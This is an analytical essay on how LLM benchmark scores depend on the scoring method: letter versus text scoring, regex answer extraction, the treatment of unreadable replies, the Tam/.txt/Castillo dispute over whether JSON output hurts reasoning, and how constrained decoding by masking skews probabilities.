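Competition can't always change the outcome. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines its total amount as

sum over the options of (probability of all wordings of the option − probability of the listed wording)

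If the total probability off the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options, the top option stays first however that probability is divided among the listed options. For example, this holds when the top two have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and the total off the list is 0.1. As the paper's title indicates, moving more probability onto the listed options doesn't guarantee a better score.

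### Letters as a skill that models learn

A weak model may know the answer and still be unable to express it as a letter. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, applied letter scoring and text scoring to 15 base models. These are models that developers have trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Three of them show how differently the two rules can treat a model:

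| Model | ARC-Easy, letters | ARC-Easy, text | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 25.3% | 80.6% | 27.2% | 49.7% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 69.6% | 75.3% | 50.6% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.7% | 89.6% | 93.7% | 69.0% |

Letter scoring requires a model to work out which option fits and connect it to its label. Text scoring only requires the right words to be a likely continuation of the question, and base models are trained to predict continuations. Falcon 7B scores at chance on ARC-Easy with letters, but its 80.6% with text shows that it has much of the knowledge. StableLM 2, a far smaller model, leads Falcon 7B by 44 points with letters but trails it by 5 with text.

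Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo 7B's MMLU scores during training. Its score with letters stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens into training, then rose above its score with text. Someone who watched only the letter score might have thought the model had suddenly begun to learn the subjects, but text scoring had been detecting some of that knowledge all along.

For strong models, text scoring is the rule that understates ability. It can't handle an option such as "none of the above", and it favors common wordings over rare ones. The model also never sees the options, so Llama 3 70B's 25-point advantage with letters on ARC-Challenge comes partly from seeing the options and partly from the faults of text scoring. On HellaSwag, where the options continue a passage, the same model scored 89.1% with letters and 89.5% with text.

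Scores are often published without the rule that produced them. Meta reports a score of 78.6% for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, while the Open LLM Leaderboard reports 60.2%, both with 25 solved examples in the prompt. Meta scored the letters of the answer choices, and the leaderboard scored their text.

The way a program measures length can also bias scores. Some programs divide by the number of characters instead of tokens, which favours "yes" on yes-or-no questions because it is one letter longer than "no". OLMES therefore fixes the calculation for each test. It also has testers score every model with both letters and text and report the better result. This avoids underestimating Falcon 7B's knowledge, but a ranking may then compare scores from two different tasks. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Falcon 7B scores 49.7% from text and StableLM 2 scores 50.6% from letters. Because the tasks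 differ, the 0.9-point gap is weak evidence of which model has more science knowledge.

### The likeliest letter and the written answer

Developers train chat models to reply conversationally, so the first token is often a word like "Sure". Letter scoring still picks the most probable option letter at that first token, even if the model goes on to choose another. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often this letter differs from the option chosen in the written reply. They gave six chat models MMLU questions with no solved examples and asked for a single letter, then used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply.

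| Model | Questions where the two differ | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of likeliest letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two scoring rules read different answers from Llama 2 7B's output on half of the questions, yet the two accuracies differ by only 6.1 points. In many of these cases both answers are wrong, and in others the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out. The paper's headline figure, a mismatch of more than 60%, comes from survey questions about public opinion, which the Llama models often refused to answer.

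In Hugging Face's comparison, by contrast, scoring the model's most likely letter and scoring the letter it wrote gave results within 2.4 points of each other. Each question in that comparison followed five solved examples, so the models had a pattern to copy. But an example can also skew the letter probabilities. On the opinion questions, Wang and colleagues tried a template with placeholder text that ended in "Answer: C". For Llama 2 70B, C was then the most likely letter about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

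The two scoring rules treat refusals differently. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero, but letter scoring still recorded a choice. Those choices may show that the model can tell some right answers from wrong ones, but a user would have received only refusals.

When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options of the opinion questions, written answers were also more stable than answers read from letter probabilities for five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up study, also found written answers more robust, except for Mistral, whose written answers matched its most likely letters. Some of the sensitivity to option order described in the previous section may therefore come from reading letter probabilities, and may be weaker in what chat models write.

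### Replies that the extraction rule misses

Most programs extract the answer from a written reply with a regular expression, a search pattern such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared such patterns with human readers on replies from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The patterns' agreement with the readers was 97.9 out of 100 when the prompt imposed an answer format, but 84.3 when the model wrote a chain of thought.

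A strict output format makes answers easy to find but can leave the model no room to reason. Letting the model reason freely may improve its answers but make them harder to find. Molfese and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off. Letter scoring, as these studies apply it, uses only the first token of the output, so no written reasoning can affect the score. If a score rises when testers drop a strict format, the improvement from reasoning may be larger than the rise, because the scoring program may now miss some correct answers. A common compromise is to let the model reason freely and then ask for a final line in a fixed form.

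How often a regular expression finds an answer depends on the model. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), it found none in 47.4% of Llama 3 3B's replies on MMLU-Pro, compared with 16.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 6.0% for the 70-billion one. For Gemma 3 27B, the share was only 1.3%. Larger models don't always follow the format more reliably, though. On GPQA, the share was 21.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus and 4.9% for the 8-billion version.

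These rates limit what a score can show. Let s be the share of replies that the program marks correct and u the share it cannot read. If it read all the others properly, then

s ≤ share of replies with the correct answer ≤ s + u

For Llama 3 3B on MMLU-Pro, the two limits are 47.4 points apart. Any ranking of that model against others with scores in this range would reflect how answers are extracted as much as the models' knowledge.

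A small formatting slip can stop a pattern from finding an answer. In *ABCD* (2026), the main pattern found an answer in more than 95% of most models' replies to MMLU-Pro but in only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, which tended to make slips such as leaving out a space. A looser pattern can recover such answers, but it may also find answers that aren't there. If nothing else matches, MMLU-Pro's own program takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. From the reply "A person can't fit in a cup, so the whirlpool bath is best", it would extract "A", the coffee cup. The program would record this as a wrong answer rather than a failure to find one, so the mistake wouldn't show up in the failure rate.

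*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that reasoning models still frequently depart from the requested format, so it uses a second language model to extract every answer. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure that takes less compute, using a regular expression first and a language model only for replies in which the expression finds nothing. The language model can recover answers that the expression missed, but answers that the expression misread go unchecked. Language models also make mistakes when extracting answers, so testers still need to compare a sample of the extracted answers with human readings. They need to do the same for answer matching.

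### Not knowing, not finishing and not being read

An item may be marked wrong because the model didn't know the answer or because the scoring rule didn't find it. With reasoning models, it is often also possible that the model never reached an answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines replies to problems whose answers are whole numbers. On problems beyond a model's usual capacity, the median correct reply used about 2,100 reasoning tokens, and the median reply with a wrong number used about 2,700. The median reply with no number used about 6,400, and nearly all of these replies ended at the length limit. A better extraction rule can't recover an answer that the model never wrote. A higher limit might help, although some of the models might still not have reached an answer.

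On the MATH benchmark, too, most extraction failures occurred because the model hadn't put a final answer in the required box, according to *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026). Few came from the program that compares expressions. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the extraction program tried several patterns in turn, falling back on the last standalone number in the reply. It failed to extract a number from fewer than 0.1% of replies, but the number it extracted wasn't necessarily the model's final answer.

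To tell these cases apart, testers can save the full replies, note which ones hit the length limit and have people read a sample of the rest. If a reader finds a clear correct answer, the scoring rule was at fault. If the answer is clear but wrong, the model got the question wrong, whatever the format.

### Counting an unreadable answer as wrong

Suppose a program scores 100 replies to four-option questions. It marks 60 correct and 30 wrong, and can't read an answer from the other 10. Counting the 10 as wrong gives a score of 60%. Leaving them out gives 60/90, or 66.7%. *ABCD* picks a random option when a model produces no answer, which would give 62.5% on average.

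Leaving unreadable replies out of the score is usually the worst choice, because they are rarely a random sample. A model that runs out of space on hard problems would be scored mostly on easy ones, and could outrank a model that finished everything. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning test, counts unreadable replies as wrong. The test instructs models to write a "Final Answer:" line, and its program ignores differences in capitals and spacing around the answer. If the line is missing, the program takes the last standalone number or true-or-false value in the reply.

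Counting unreadable replies as wrong is justified when the claim being tested includes the model's ability to give a usable answer. A function call that software can't read has failed, and a model that exceeds its length limit has not solved the problem within that limit. If the claim is only about what the model knows, the policy is defensible when the prompt states the required form clearly, the program accepts obvious variants (such as the right option with a missing space), and too few replies are unreadable to change the comparison.

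Even a careful policy can misclassify replies that stop early. If a limit cut the model off after "7 × 12 = 84" in the baker problem from the first section, PetriBench's fallback rule would extract 84 and mark it wrong. If the limit cut it off after "84 − 30 = 54", the same rule would give full credit, although the model had not stated a final answer in either case.

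## The dispute over whether JSON lowers reasoning scores

In August 2024, researchers at the company Appier and National Taiwan University reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a structured format such as JSON. In November, .txt, a company that makes structured-output software, published a rebuttal that attributed the lower scores to flaws in the experiment. In December, the developer Dylan Castillo reran the tests and found that each side was partly right.

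The models in this dispute date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how a 2026 model would perform. The dispute is still a useful case in experimental design, because both sides sometimes changed the prompt, the software and the grader together and then attributed the result to the format.

### The original experiment

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared four conditions. In the natural-language condition, the model answered almost freely in ordinary text, but the prompts asked for a set phrase such as "The final answer is". In the format-request condition, the prompt described a schema in JSON, XML or YAML. In JSON mode, the researchers switched on a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. In two-step formatting, the model answered in ordinary text and then converted its answer to the schema.

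Three of the tasks tested reasoning. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of a list of names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes "nrdn". In Shuffled Objects, it works out where things end up after a series of swaps. The other four tasks tested classification, where the model picks a label from a fixed list. In these, it diagnoses one of 49 possible diseases (DDXPlus), identifies the topic of a financial text (MultiFin), judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and identifies types of stereotype.

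The main models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Tam and colleagues later added Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, but left out larger models because of the cost. They wrote three descriptions of each task and three of each format, and averaged the scores over all nine combinations. Averaging makes the scores depend less on any one wording, but the wordings can still be poor. For example, one Shuffled Objects prompt refers to "four" choices but lists seven letters.

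On GSM8K, they also tried a looser request that asked for JSON without specifying any fields:

| Model | Ordinary text | JSON, no schema | JSON, stated schema | Unreadable JSON replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.33% | 89.66% | 89.21% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.51% | 86.99% | 23.44% | 60.07% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.99% | 74.70% | 49.25% | 0.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.13% | 64.67% | 48.90% | 22.75% |

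Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for JSON lowered its score by about one point, and stating the schema lowered it by another 25. Almost all of its replies were readable, so broken JSON can't explain the loss. But the loss depended heavily on the wording and the notation. The standard deviation across the nine prompts was 12.0 points with a schema and 1.1 without. When the schema was in YAML, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 73.85%, close to its score in ordinary text. If structured output lowered scores in general, YAML should have lowered them too.

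Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 86.99% in ordinary text to 23.44% in JSON, but 60.07% of its JSON replies could not be parsed. If all of those contained the right answer, its JSON score would be 83.5%, about 3.5 points below its ordinary-text score. Most of the loss could therefore come from broken syntax rather than worse arithmetic. The same calculation for Llama 3 8B gives an upper limit of 71.7%.

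Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the gaps between formats. They cited Llama 3 8B, which scored 70.1% on Last Letter in ordinary text and 28.0% in JSON, though only 0.15% of its JSON replies could not be parsed. Their conclusion holds for that case and for GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, but not for Claude 3 Haiku on GSM8K. When they had Claude repair the broken replies, scores improved.

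Some reasoning scores rose when models were asked for a format. With JSON, Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 65.4% to 77.0% on Last Letter, and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 36.6% to 49.3% on Shuffled Objects. Two-step formatting scored almost the same as ordinary text for most models, as expected, since the model solves the problem before it starts on the JSON. Llama 3 8B scored slightly lower because it occasionally made mistakes in the conversion.

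On classification tasks, JSON mode beat ordinary text in 9 of the 12 combinations of task and model for which the paper gives both scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash had by far the largest gain, from 41.6% to 84.9% on DDXPlus. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by limiting the possible answers. They also mention that ordinary replies may have caused parsing errors, in which case part of the gain came from easier grading rather than better diagnosis.

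### Answering before reasoning

The lowest scores in the study came from JSON mode on Last Letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in ordinary text, 25.2% when asked for JSON and 1.8% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues found that every JSON-mode reply put the `answer` field before the `reason` field.

Software that reads JSON looks fields up by name, so these two records are interchangeable to a program:

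`{"reason": "Ian ends in n, Peter in r, Bernard in d, Stephen in n", "answer": "nrdn"}`

`{"answer": "nrdn", "reason": "Ian ends in n, Peter in r, Bernard in d, Stephen in n"}`

In the first record, the model lists the letters and then copies them. In the second, it has to produce all four letters before writing anything about the names. The prompt had asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step, but the second record's field order removed the chain of thought.

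The 1.8% therefore measures how well GPT-3.5 Turbo does on Last Letter when it answers without reasoning first. Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.7%) and Llama 3 8B (7.6%) scored similarly low in JSON mode, which suggests that they also answered before reasoning, but the paper counts such responses only for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

This finding weakens the paper's claim that stricter formats generally do more harm to reasoning. JSON mode was the strictest condition and had the worst scores on Last Letter, but valid JSON doesn't require the answer to come first. A schema that enforced `reason` before `answer` would have been even stricter and would have restored the reasoning step. Llama 3 8B's results on GSM8K also went against the claim, with 65.4% in JSON mode and 48.9% under the looser format request.

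### The rebuttal from .txt

.txt published its response on 20 November 2024, after rerunning the experiments with Outlines, an open-source library for constrained decoding. The company has a commercial interest in the answer. Its co-founder and chief executive, Rémi Louf, co-maintains Outlines, according to a talk page from the conference organiser AI Engineer. The company published its code, so others could check the results.

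In his response, *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt pointed out that structured output had done better on several classification tasks in the original study. He also argued that the prompts for text and structured output were too different to compare, and that the structured prompts left out information the model needed. He objected that the study relied heavily on a second language model to read the answers, and that it confused JSON mode with structured generation in general.

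His best evidence is a recorded prompt for Llama 3 8B in JSON mode on Last Letter. After describing the task, the prompt includes the instruction "You must use the tool", but it doesn't mention JSON, name a tool or list any fields. A person wouldn't know what to write either. Llama 3 8B scored below 10% in this condition.

#### Three ways of reading the same replies

Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers and called it a "perfect text parser". To test that description, Kurt took Llama 3 8B's recorded Last Letter replies for one natural-language prompt with one solved example, and graded them in three ways:

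| Way of reading the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strict search pattern | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 |
| More flexible search patterns | 0.61 |

The replies were identical, so the entire 26-point range comes from the grader. The strict pattern missed answers such as "e-S-S-E", "AAA R" and one in quotation marks. Kurt wrote the flexible patterns after seeing these misses, so they fit this set of replies and might do worse on others. The flexible patterns beat Claude by only about six answers out of 150.

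The appendix to Tam and colleagues' study shows how much scores can depend on the grader. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo's text replies scored 43.7% when matched against a strict pattern and 75.5% when Claude read them. The model scored 49.25% with a JSON schema, so strict matching would have turned the study's most striking loss from JSON into a gain.

#### The rerun

Kurt then reran Llama 3 8B after correcting the solved example in the Last Letter prompt, which had shown two names although every question has four. With the corrected prompt, the model scored 0.66 when it wrote ordinary text and 0.68 when Outlines forced it to write between 30 and 250 characters of reasoning, followed by the set answer phrase.

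For JSON he wrote a new prompt, with a clearer layout and a complete example in the required schema. It scored 0.73 without enforcement and 0.77 with it. The results for all three tasks were similar:

| Task | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Last Letter | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Shuffled Objects | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Kurt took this as clear evidence that structured generation does not hurt performance. But the column labels are misleading for GSM8K and Last Letter, where the "unstructured" prompt also asked for JSON and showed JSON examples. The only difference was that nothing enforced the format. These two rows are evidence that constrained decoding did no harm to a model already trying to write JSON, but without a free-generation baseline, they can't show whether asking for JSON did harm.

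*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) repeated the three tasks using Kurt's prompts, a newer model (Llama 3.1 8B) and four programs for constrained decoding. With each program, the model scored the same as or slightly higher than it did with the same prompt and no enforcement. On GSM8K, for instance, it scored 80.1% without enforcement and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it. This supports Kurt's result about enforcement, but neither Kurt nor this study tested ordinary text.

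An earlier test by .txt itself suggests that the missing comparison matters. In *Structured Generation Improves LLM performance*, a small open model scored 63.4% on GSM8K with a question-and-answer prompt and 18.9% with a JSON prompt. With the structure enforced, it scored 73.8% and 71.1%. Some or all of the 44.5-point drop without enforcement may have come from replies that the grader couldn't read.

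#### The reply to .txt

Tam and colleagues replied in the comments on the Hugging Face page for *Let Me Speak Freely?* that Kurt's baseline used a prompt with one solved example. That prompt had scored 57.33%, while the same prompt without an example had scored 78.00%, slightly above the 77% from Kurt's best JSON set-up. Averaged over all nine prompts, ordinary text scored 70.07% without an example and 44.64% with one.

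So the example was lowering the scores for ordinary text, and Kurt's improvements to JSON only raised its score to about that of a text prompt from the original study. But the reply doesn't show that JSON is worse. A prompt that scored 78% is no better than one that scored 77%, since the difference on 150 questions is one or two answers. Tam and colleagues add that JSON still did worse when they averaged its scores over several prompts, but an average over unpolished prompts doesn't establish how JSON would score with a carefully written one.

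### Castillo's replication

Kurt had tested one model. Castillo accepted most of his criticisms but doubted that Kurt's result would hold for other models, especially commercial ones, whose users have less control over decoding. He first reran .txt's code for Llama 3 8B. Then, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), he fixed the baseline. His unstructured GSM8K prompt asked for reasoning in ordinary text and a last line beginning "ANSWER:". The structured prompt asked for the same content in two JSON fields. Each prompt had three solved examples.

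With these prompts, Llama 3 8B scored 79.98% in text and 79.45% in JSON on GSM8K (−0.5 points), 74.00% and 78.00% on Last Letter (+4.0), and 42.68% and 43.90% on Shuffled Objects (+1.2). These results support Kurt's conclusion better than his own table does, because they compare JSON with something close to free generation.

Castillo then gave the same tasks to GPT-4o mini. He tried function calling, JSON mode and constrained decoding with a schema, and ran each with and without three solved examples:

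| Task | Solved examples | Ordinary text | Function calling | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 94.31% | 92.12% | 93.33% | 93.48% |
| GSM8K | 3 | 93.86% | 92.72% | 93.25% | 92.95% |
| Last Letter | 0 | 87.33% | 88.00% | 90.00% | 87.33% |
| Last Letter | 3 | 92.00% | 94.67% | 90.00% | 93.33% |
| Shuffled Objects | 0 | 95.12% | 79.67% | 81.71% | 89.84% |
| Shuffled Objects | 3 | 92.68% | 69.51% | 62.60% | 65.85% |

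On GSM8K and Last Letter, every structured method scored within 3 points of ordinary text. On Shuffled Objects, every structured method scored lower than ordinary text. The smallest gap was 5.3 points, for an enforced schema without examples. Castillo's percentages fit a test of 246 questions, so that gap amounts to 13 answers and is not decisive by itself. But function calling and JSON mode scored 13 to 15 points lower without examples, and all three structured methods scored 23 to 30 points lower with examples.

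Bad prompting is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o mini's results than for Llama's. In Tam and colleagues' original results, ordinary text led the enforced schema by only about one point on Shuffled Objects, 82.85% to 81.77%. Castillo's clearer prompts raised both scores, but they raised the text score more, so the gap grew, and he could not close it with further adjustments. The solved examples unexpectedly lowered the enforced-schema score by 24 points and the text score by 2, and Castillo doesn't establish why. A different set of examples might have produced a much smaller gap.

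In his grading, he allowed up to three retries when a reply couldn't be parsed, which mainly helped function calling, while his parser for ordinary text helped that format by ignoring a comma or full stop at the end. Neither difference looks large enough to explain the losses on Shuffled Objects. Fan later found that GPT-4o mini lost 24 points on a similar object-tracking task, with a much longer JSON prompt, but only 4 points on GSM8K.

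### What each objection defeats

Kurt's point about classification does little to rebut the study. Tam and colleagues reported the gains in classification themselves, and their abstract claims harm only to reasoning. His point does count against anyone who cites the study as proof that structured output makes models worse at everything.

The objection about unequal prompts weakens the JSON-mode results much more than the format-request results. Tam and colleagues used one template for ordinary text and for format requests, changing only the description of the format. The measured loss of about 25 points when GPT-3.5 Turbo received a JSON schema therefore still stands, and nobody in this dispute reran that model. But that loss doesn't support a general claim about JSON, because the score varied so much between wordings and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost so little in YAML.

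For Llama 3 8B, writing the answer in JSON does not inevitably lower reasoning scores. In the original study, the model lost 26 points on GSM8K and 42 on Last Letter when asked for JSON. In Castillo's matched comparison, it lost almost nothing on GSM8K and gained on Last Letter. Castillo also enforced the schema and supplied examples, so a developer who only asks for JSON might still see losses like those in the original study.

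In the original data, models did better on GSM8K when the prompt didn't state a schema, but a model asked only for "JSON" can choose fields that suit its reasoning. When it must use a tool with undescribed fields, it has to fit its reply to requirements it has never seen. Llama's JSON-mode score on Last Letter is therefore not evidence that constrained decoding damages reasoning, and the key-order finding rules out GPT-3.5 Turbo's score as well. Neither Kurt's objection nor the key-order finding explains the losses under format requests, because those prompts stated the schema and put the reasoning first.

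Kurt's parser comparison shows that Claude's parsing wasn't "perfect", but not that it inflated the scores for ordinary text. His own flexible patterns scored ordinary text higher than Claude did, so using them would have widened the gap with JSON. The more serious problem is that the grading was uneven. Claude could find an answer in untidy prose, while a JSON reply with a syntax error evidently scored nothing until a second call repaired it. This accounts for much of the apparent drop in GSM8K scores for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. Syntax errors are evidence that JSON makes output less usable, but not that it weakens reasoning.

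The study provides limited evidence about constrained decoding because JSON mode differs from structured generation. Tam and colleagues state that they assumed the commercial JSON modes worked similarly to published constrained decoding methods. Kurt describes JSON mode as a product of training, with no guarantee about the output. On Shuffled Objects without examples, GPT-4o mini scored 8 points higher with an enforced schema than in JSON mode, so treating the two as one method can mislead.

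JSON still scored below ordinary text in Castillo's test, so Kurt's "clear no" is also too strong. The test can't separate the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it, because Castillo's enforced condition did both. Lee and colleagues tested the two separately in 2026 and traced most of the loss in open models to asking for JSON.

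## Whether the loss comes from the request or from the decoder

A developer who turns on constrained decoding almost always asks for the format in the prompt as well. If the score then drops, the cause could be the request, which changes the model's input, or the decoder, which restricts the tokens it can output. Better decoding software could repair a loss caused by the decoder but not one caused by the request.

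### How masking changes the probabilities

The usual method of constrained decoding is called masking. As *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes it, a parser reads the text so far and returns the set of tokens that the grammar allows next. (A grammar is a set of rules that defines every valid output. A JSON schema can serve as one.) The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1:

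P_masked(token | text so far) = P(token | text so far) / Z for an allowed token, and 0 for any other

Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. If Z is 0.6, the decoder divides each allowed token's probability by 0.6. It computes a new Z for the next token.

According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), the mask removes a token only if the parser can prove that no valid output could follow it. The parser therefore looks ahead only to check whether some valid ending exists, without accounting for how probable that ending is.

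In the earlier example, the schema accepts only a number, and the correct answer to the baker question is 54. The model's first token is 7 with probability 0.9, starting the working "7 × 12", and 5 with probability 0.1, starting the answer 54. If the decoder does not intervene, the finished output satisfies the schema with probability 0.01 after the 7 and 0.9 after the 5.

| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Both together | Share of all valid probability | How often masking picks it |
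|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

A number can start with either digit, so the allowed tokens hold all the probability at the first step (Z is 1) and masking changes nothing. The decoder picks the 7 nine times out of ten. It then blocks the multiplication sign, which forces the model into an ending to which it had assigned a very low probability.

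The same thing can be seen in the formula for a complete valid reply, which divides by every Z along the way:

P_masked(reply) = P(reply) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … )

If the decoder blocks tokens only at the second position, the probability of a valid reply that starts with 7 rises from 0.009 to 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, and the probability of one that starts with 5 rises from 0.09 to 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. Each probability is divided by the chance that the model would have chosen an allowed second token without the constraint, so the replies it was least likely to finish in the required format increase by the largest factor.

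Grammar-aligned decoding, which Kanghee Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides every valid reply by the same number instead. That number is the total probability of all valid replies, 0.099 in the example, so the valid replies keep the proportions that the model gave them. To do this one token at a time, the software needs what *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls expected future grammaticality. This is the chance, c, that a freely written continuation will turn out valid:

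P_aligned(token | text so far) is proportional to P(token | text so far) × c(text so far, plus the token)

Masking amounts to replacing c with 1 whenever it is above zero.

Computing c exactly is infeasible for realistic grammars. A simple alternative is to let the model write freely and discard invalid replies, which gives the right proportions but would take about ten attempts per valid reply in the example. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, records each invalid text it produces and subtracts that text's probability before trying again. It can avoid an error only after encountering it, so it slows down when many errors are possible, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) reports that ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output under a full grammar for SQL, the database query language. The paper's own correction, which learns from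 samples in advance, took 3 to 4 seconds.

None of this shows that masking lowers scores in practice. The bias in the example is large because the model was unlikely to write a bare number. If the prompt asks for one, the model may already put most of its probability on valid replies, so masking would distort little.

### Measuring the two costs separately

Lee and colleagues tested how much of the loss the decoder could cause. Two of the three authors, Loris D'Antoni and Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, had also worked on Park and colleagues' paper, so they had no obvious motive to find that the decoder mattered little.

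The experiments covered six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones. The tasks were MATH-500 (500 competition problems), GPQA-Diamond, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles about who owns or does what) and WritingBench (open-ended writing). The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents. In the reasoning tasks, every format had a place for reasoning before the answer, so the models could still write a chain of thought.

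The baseline prompt contained only the task. The other prompts also showed the model the grammar, some solved examples or both, and the researchers ran each of these with and without masking. Comparing two runs with the same prompt isolates the decoder's effect. The researchers left out masking with the baseline prompt because it produced incoherent text, so the comparisons measure only the effect of adding masking to a prompt that already requests the format.

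The table gives the open models' average scores over the three reasoning tasks, with scratchpads turned off. The last two columns are format effects in points, averaged over the four formats and three prompts.

| Model | Score without a format | Request only | Request and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
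| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |

With the fullest prompt, which had both the grammar and examples, the request alone lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the decoder lowered them by a further 1.6. Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and found a statistically significant effect in 39. The request alone produced the effect in 36 of these, and in the other 3 the loss appeared only with masking.

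GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic are multiple-choice tests, so the models saw the answer options in every condition, and even the baseline wasn't quite free generation. This doesn't affect the comparison between request and decoder, but it means that only MATH-500 measures the loss from moving from open reasoning to a structured answer.

On that test the decoder matters more than the overall average suggests. Requesting JSON lowered the six models' scores by an average of 6.6 points, and masking lowered them by another 4.3. SmolLM3 lost 11.9 points from the request alone and 22.8 from the request and masking together. On GPQA-Diamond, masking added only 0.4 points to the average loss from JSON. Across the whole study, most of the loss comes from the request, but a small model doing hard mathematics in JSON is likely to lose substantially from the decoder too.

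#### Accuracy and readability

Masking raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy without any format was 61.5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that following the format better doesn't lead to better reasoning.

These scores come from a lenient grader, which gave credit for a correct answer even if the reply broke the format. That is the right choice for a study of reasoning, but it leaves out the main benefit of masking, which is that more replies are valid. If validity were independent of correctness and a strict grader rejected every invalid reply, the score would be about 32% without masking (57.3% of 55.7%) and about 51% with it. On the same replies, masking would then raise the score by roughly 19 points instead of lowering it by 1.6.

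Lee and colleagues also argue that the small gap between masked and unmasked scores limits what grammar-aligned decoding could recover. The gap is a reasonable estimate but not a strict limit, because aligned decoding reproduces the model's valid replies in their original proportions, and those replies could be more or less accurate than its replies as a whole. In the baker example, replies that start with 5 hold 91% of the probability of all valid replies, although the model rarely starts with 5.

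### Shorter replies and separate reasoning

Requesting a format could lower scores by making the model write less. Lee and colleagues paired about 110,000 structured replies with free replies to the same questions. The structured reply was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference over all pairs was 162 tokens. Correct free answers became wrong in the structured format least often when the two replies had similar lengths, and more than 40% of the time when the structured reply was much shorter or much longer. The pattern was nearly the same with and without masking.

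This fits the idea that formats make models leave out some of their reasoning, but doesn't prove it. Hard questions could produce the same pattern, because they tend to get long free answers, which can be shortened more, and models are also more likely to change their answers to them. Lost reasoning also wouldn't explain why answers changed so often in the longest structured replies. Some answers would presumably have changed even if the model had answered freely a second time.

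Better evidence comes from letting the model reason first and format its answer in a second step. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and significantly lowered it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points.

Some of that gain must have another source. Qwen3 8B scored 40.6% on GPQA-Diamond without a format and about 7 points more after two-step formatting. Reformatting alone can't make a wrong answer right. The second call may have solved some questions again, or it may have put correct answers into a form that the scoring program could recognize. In the second case, the baseline was too low and the formats reduced accuracy by more than reported.

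Turning on the models' hidden scratchpads also significantly improved accuracy in 43 of the 72 combinations, by 9.2 points on average, and lowered it in 11. The format request was still in the prompt, but it had little visible influence on the hidden reasoning. At most 3% of its sentences mentioned anything to do with formats, and models used similar numbers of tokens for a question whether or not they had to structure the answer.

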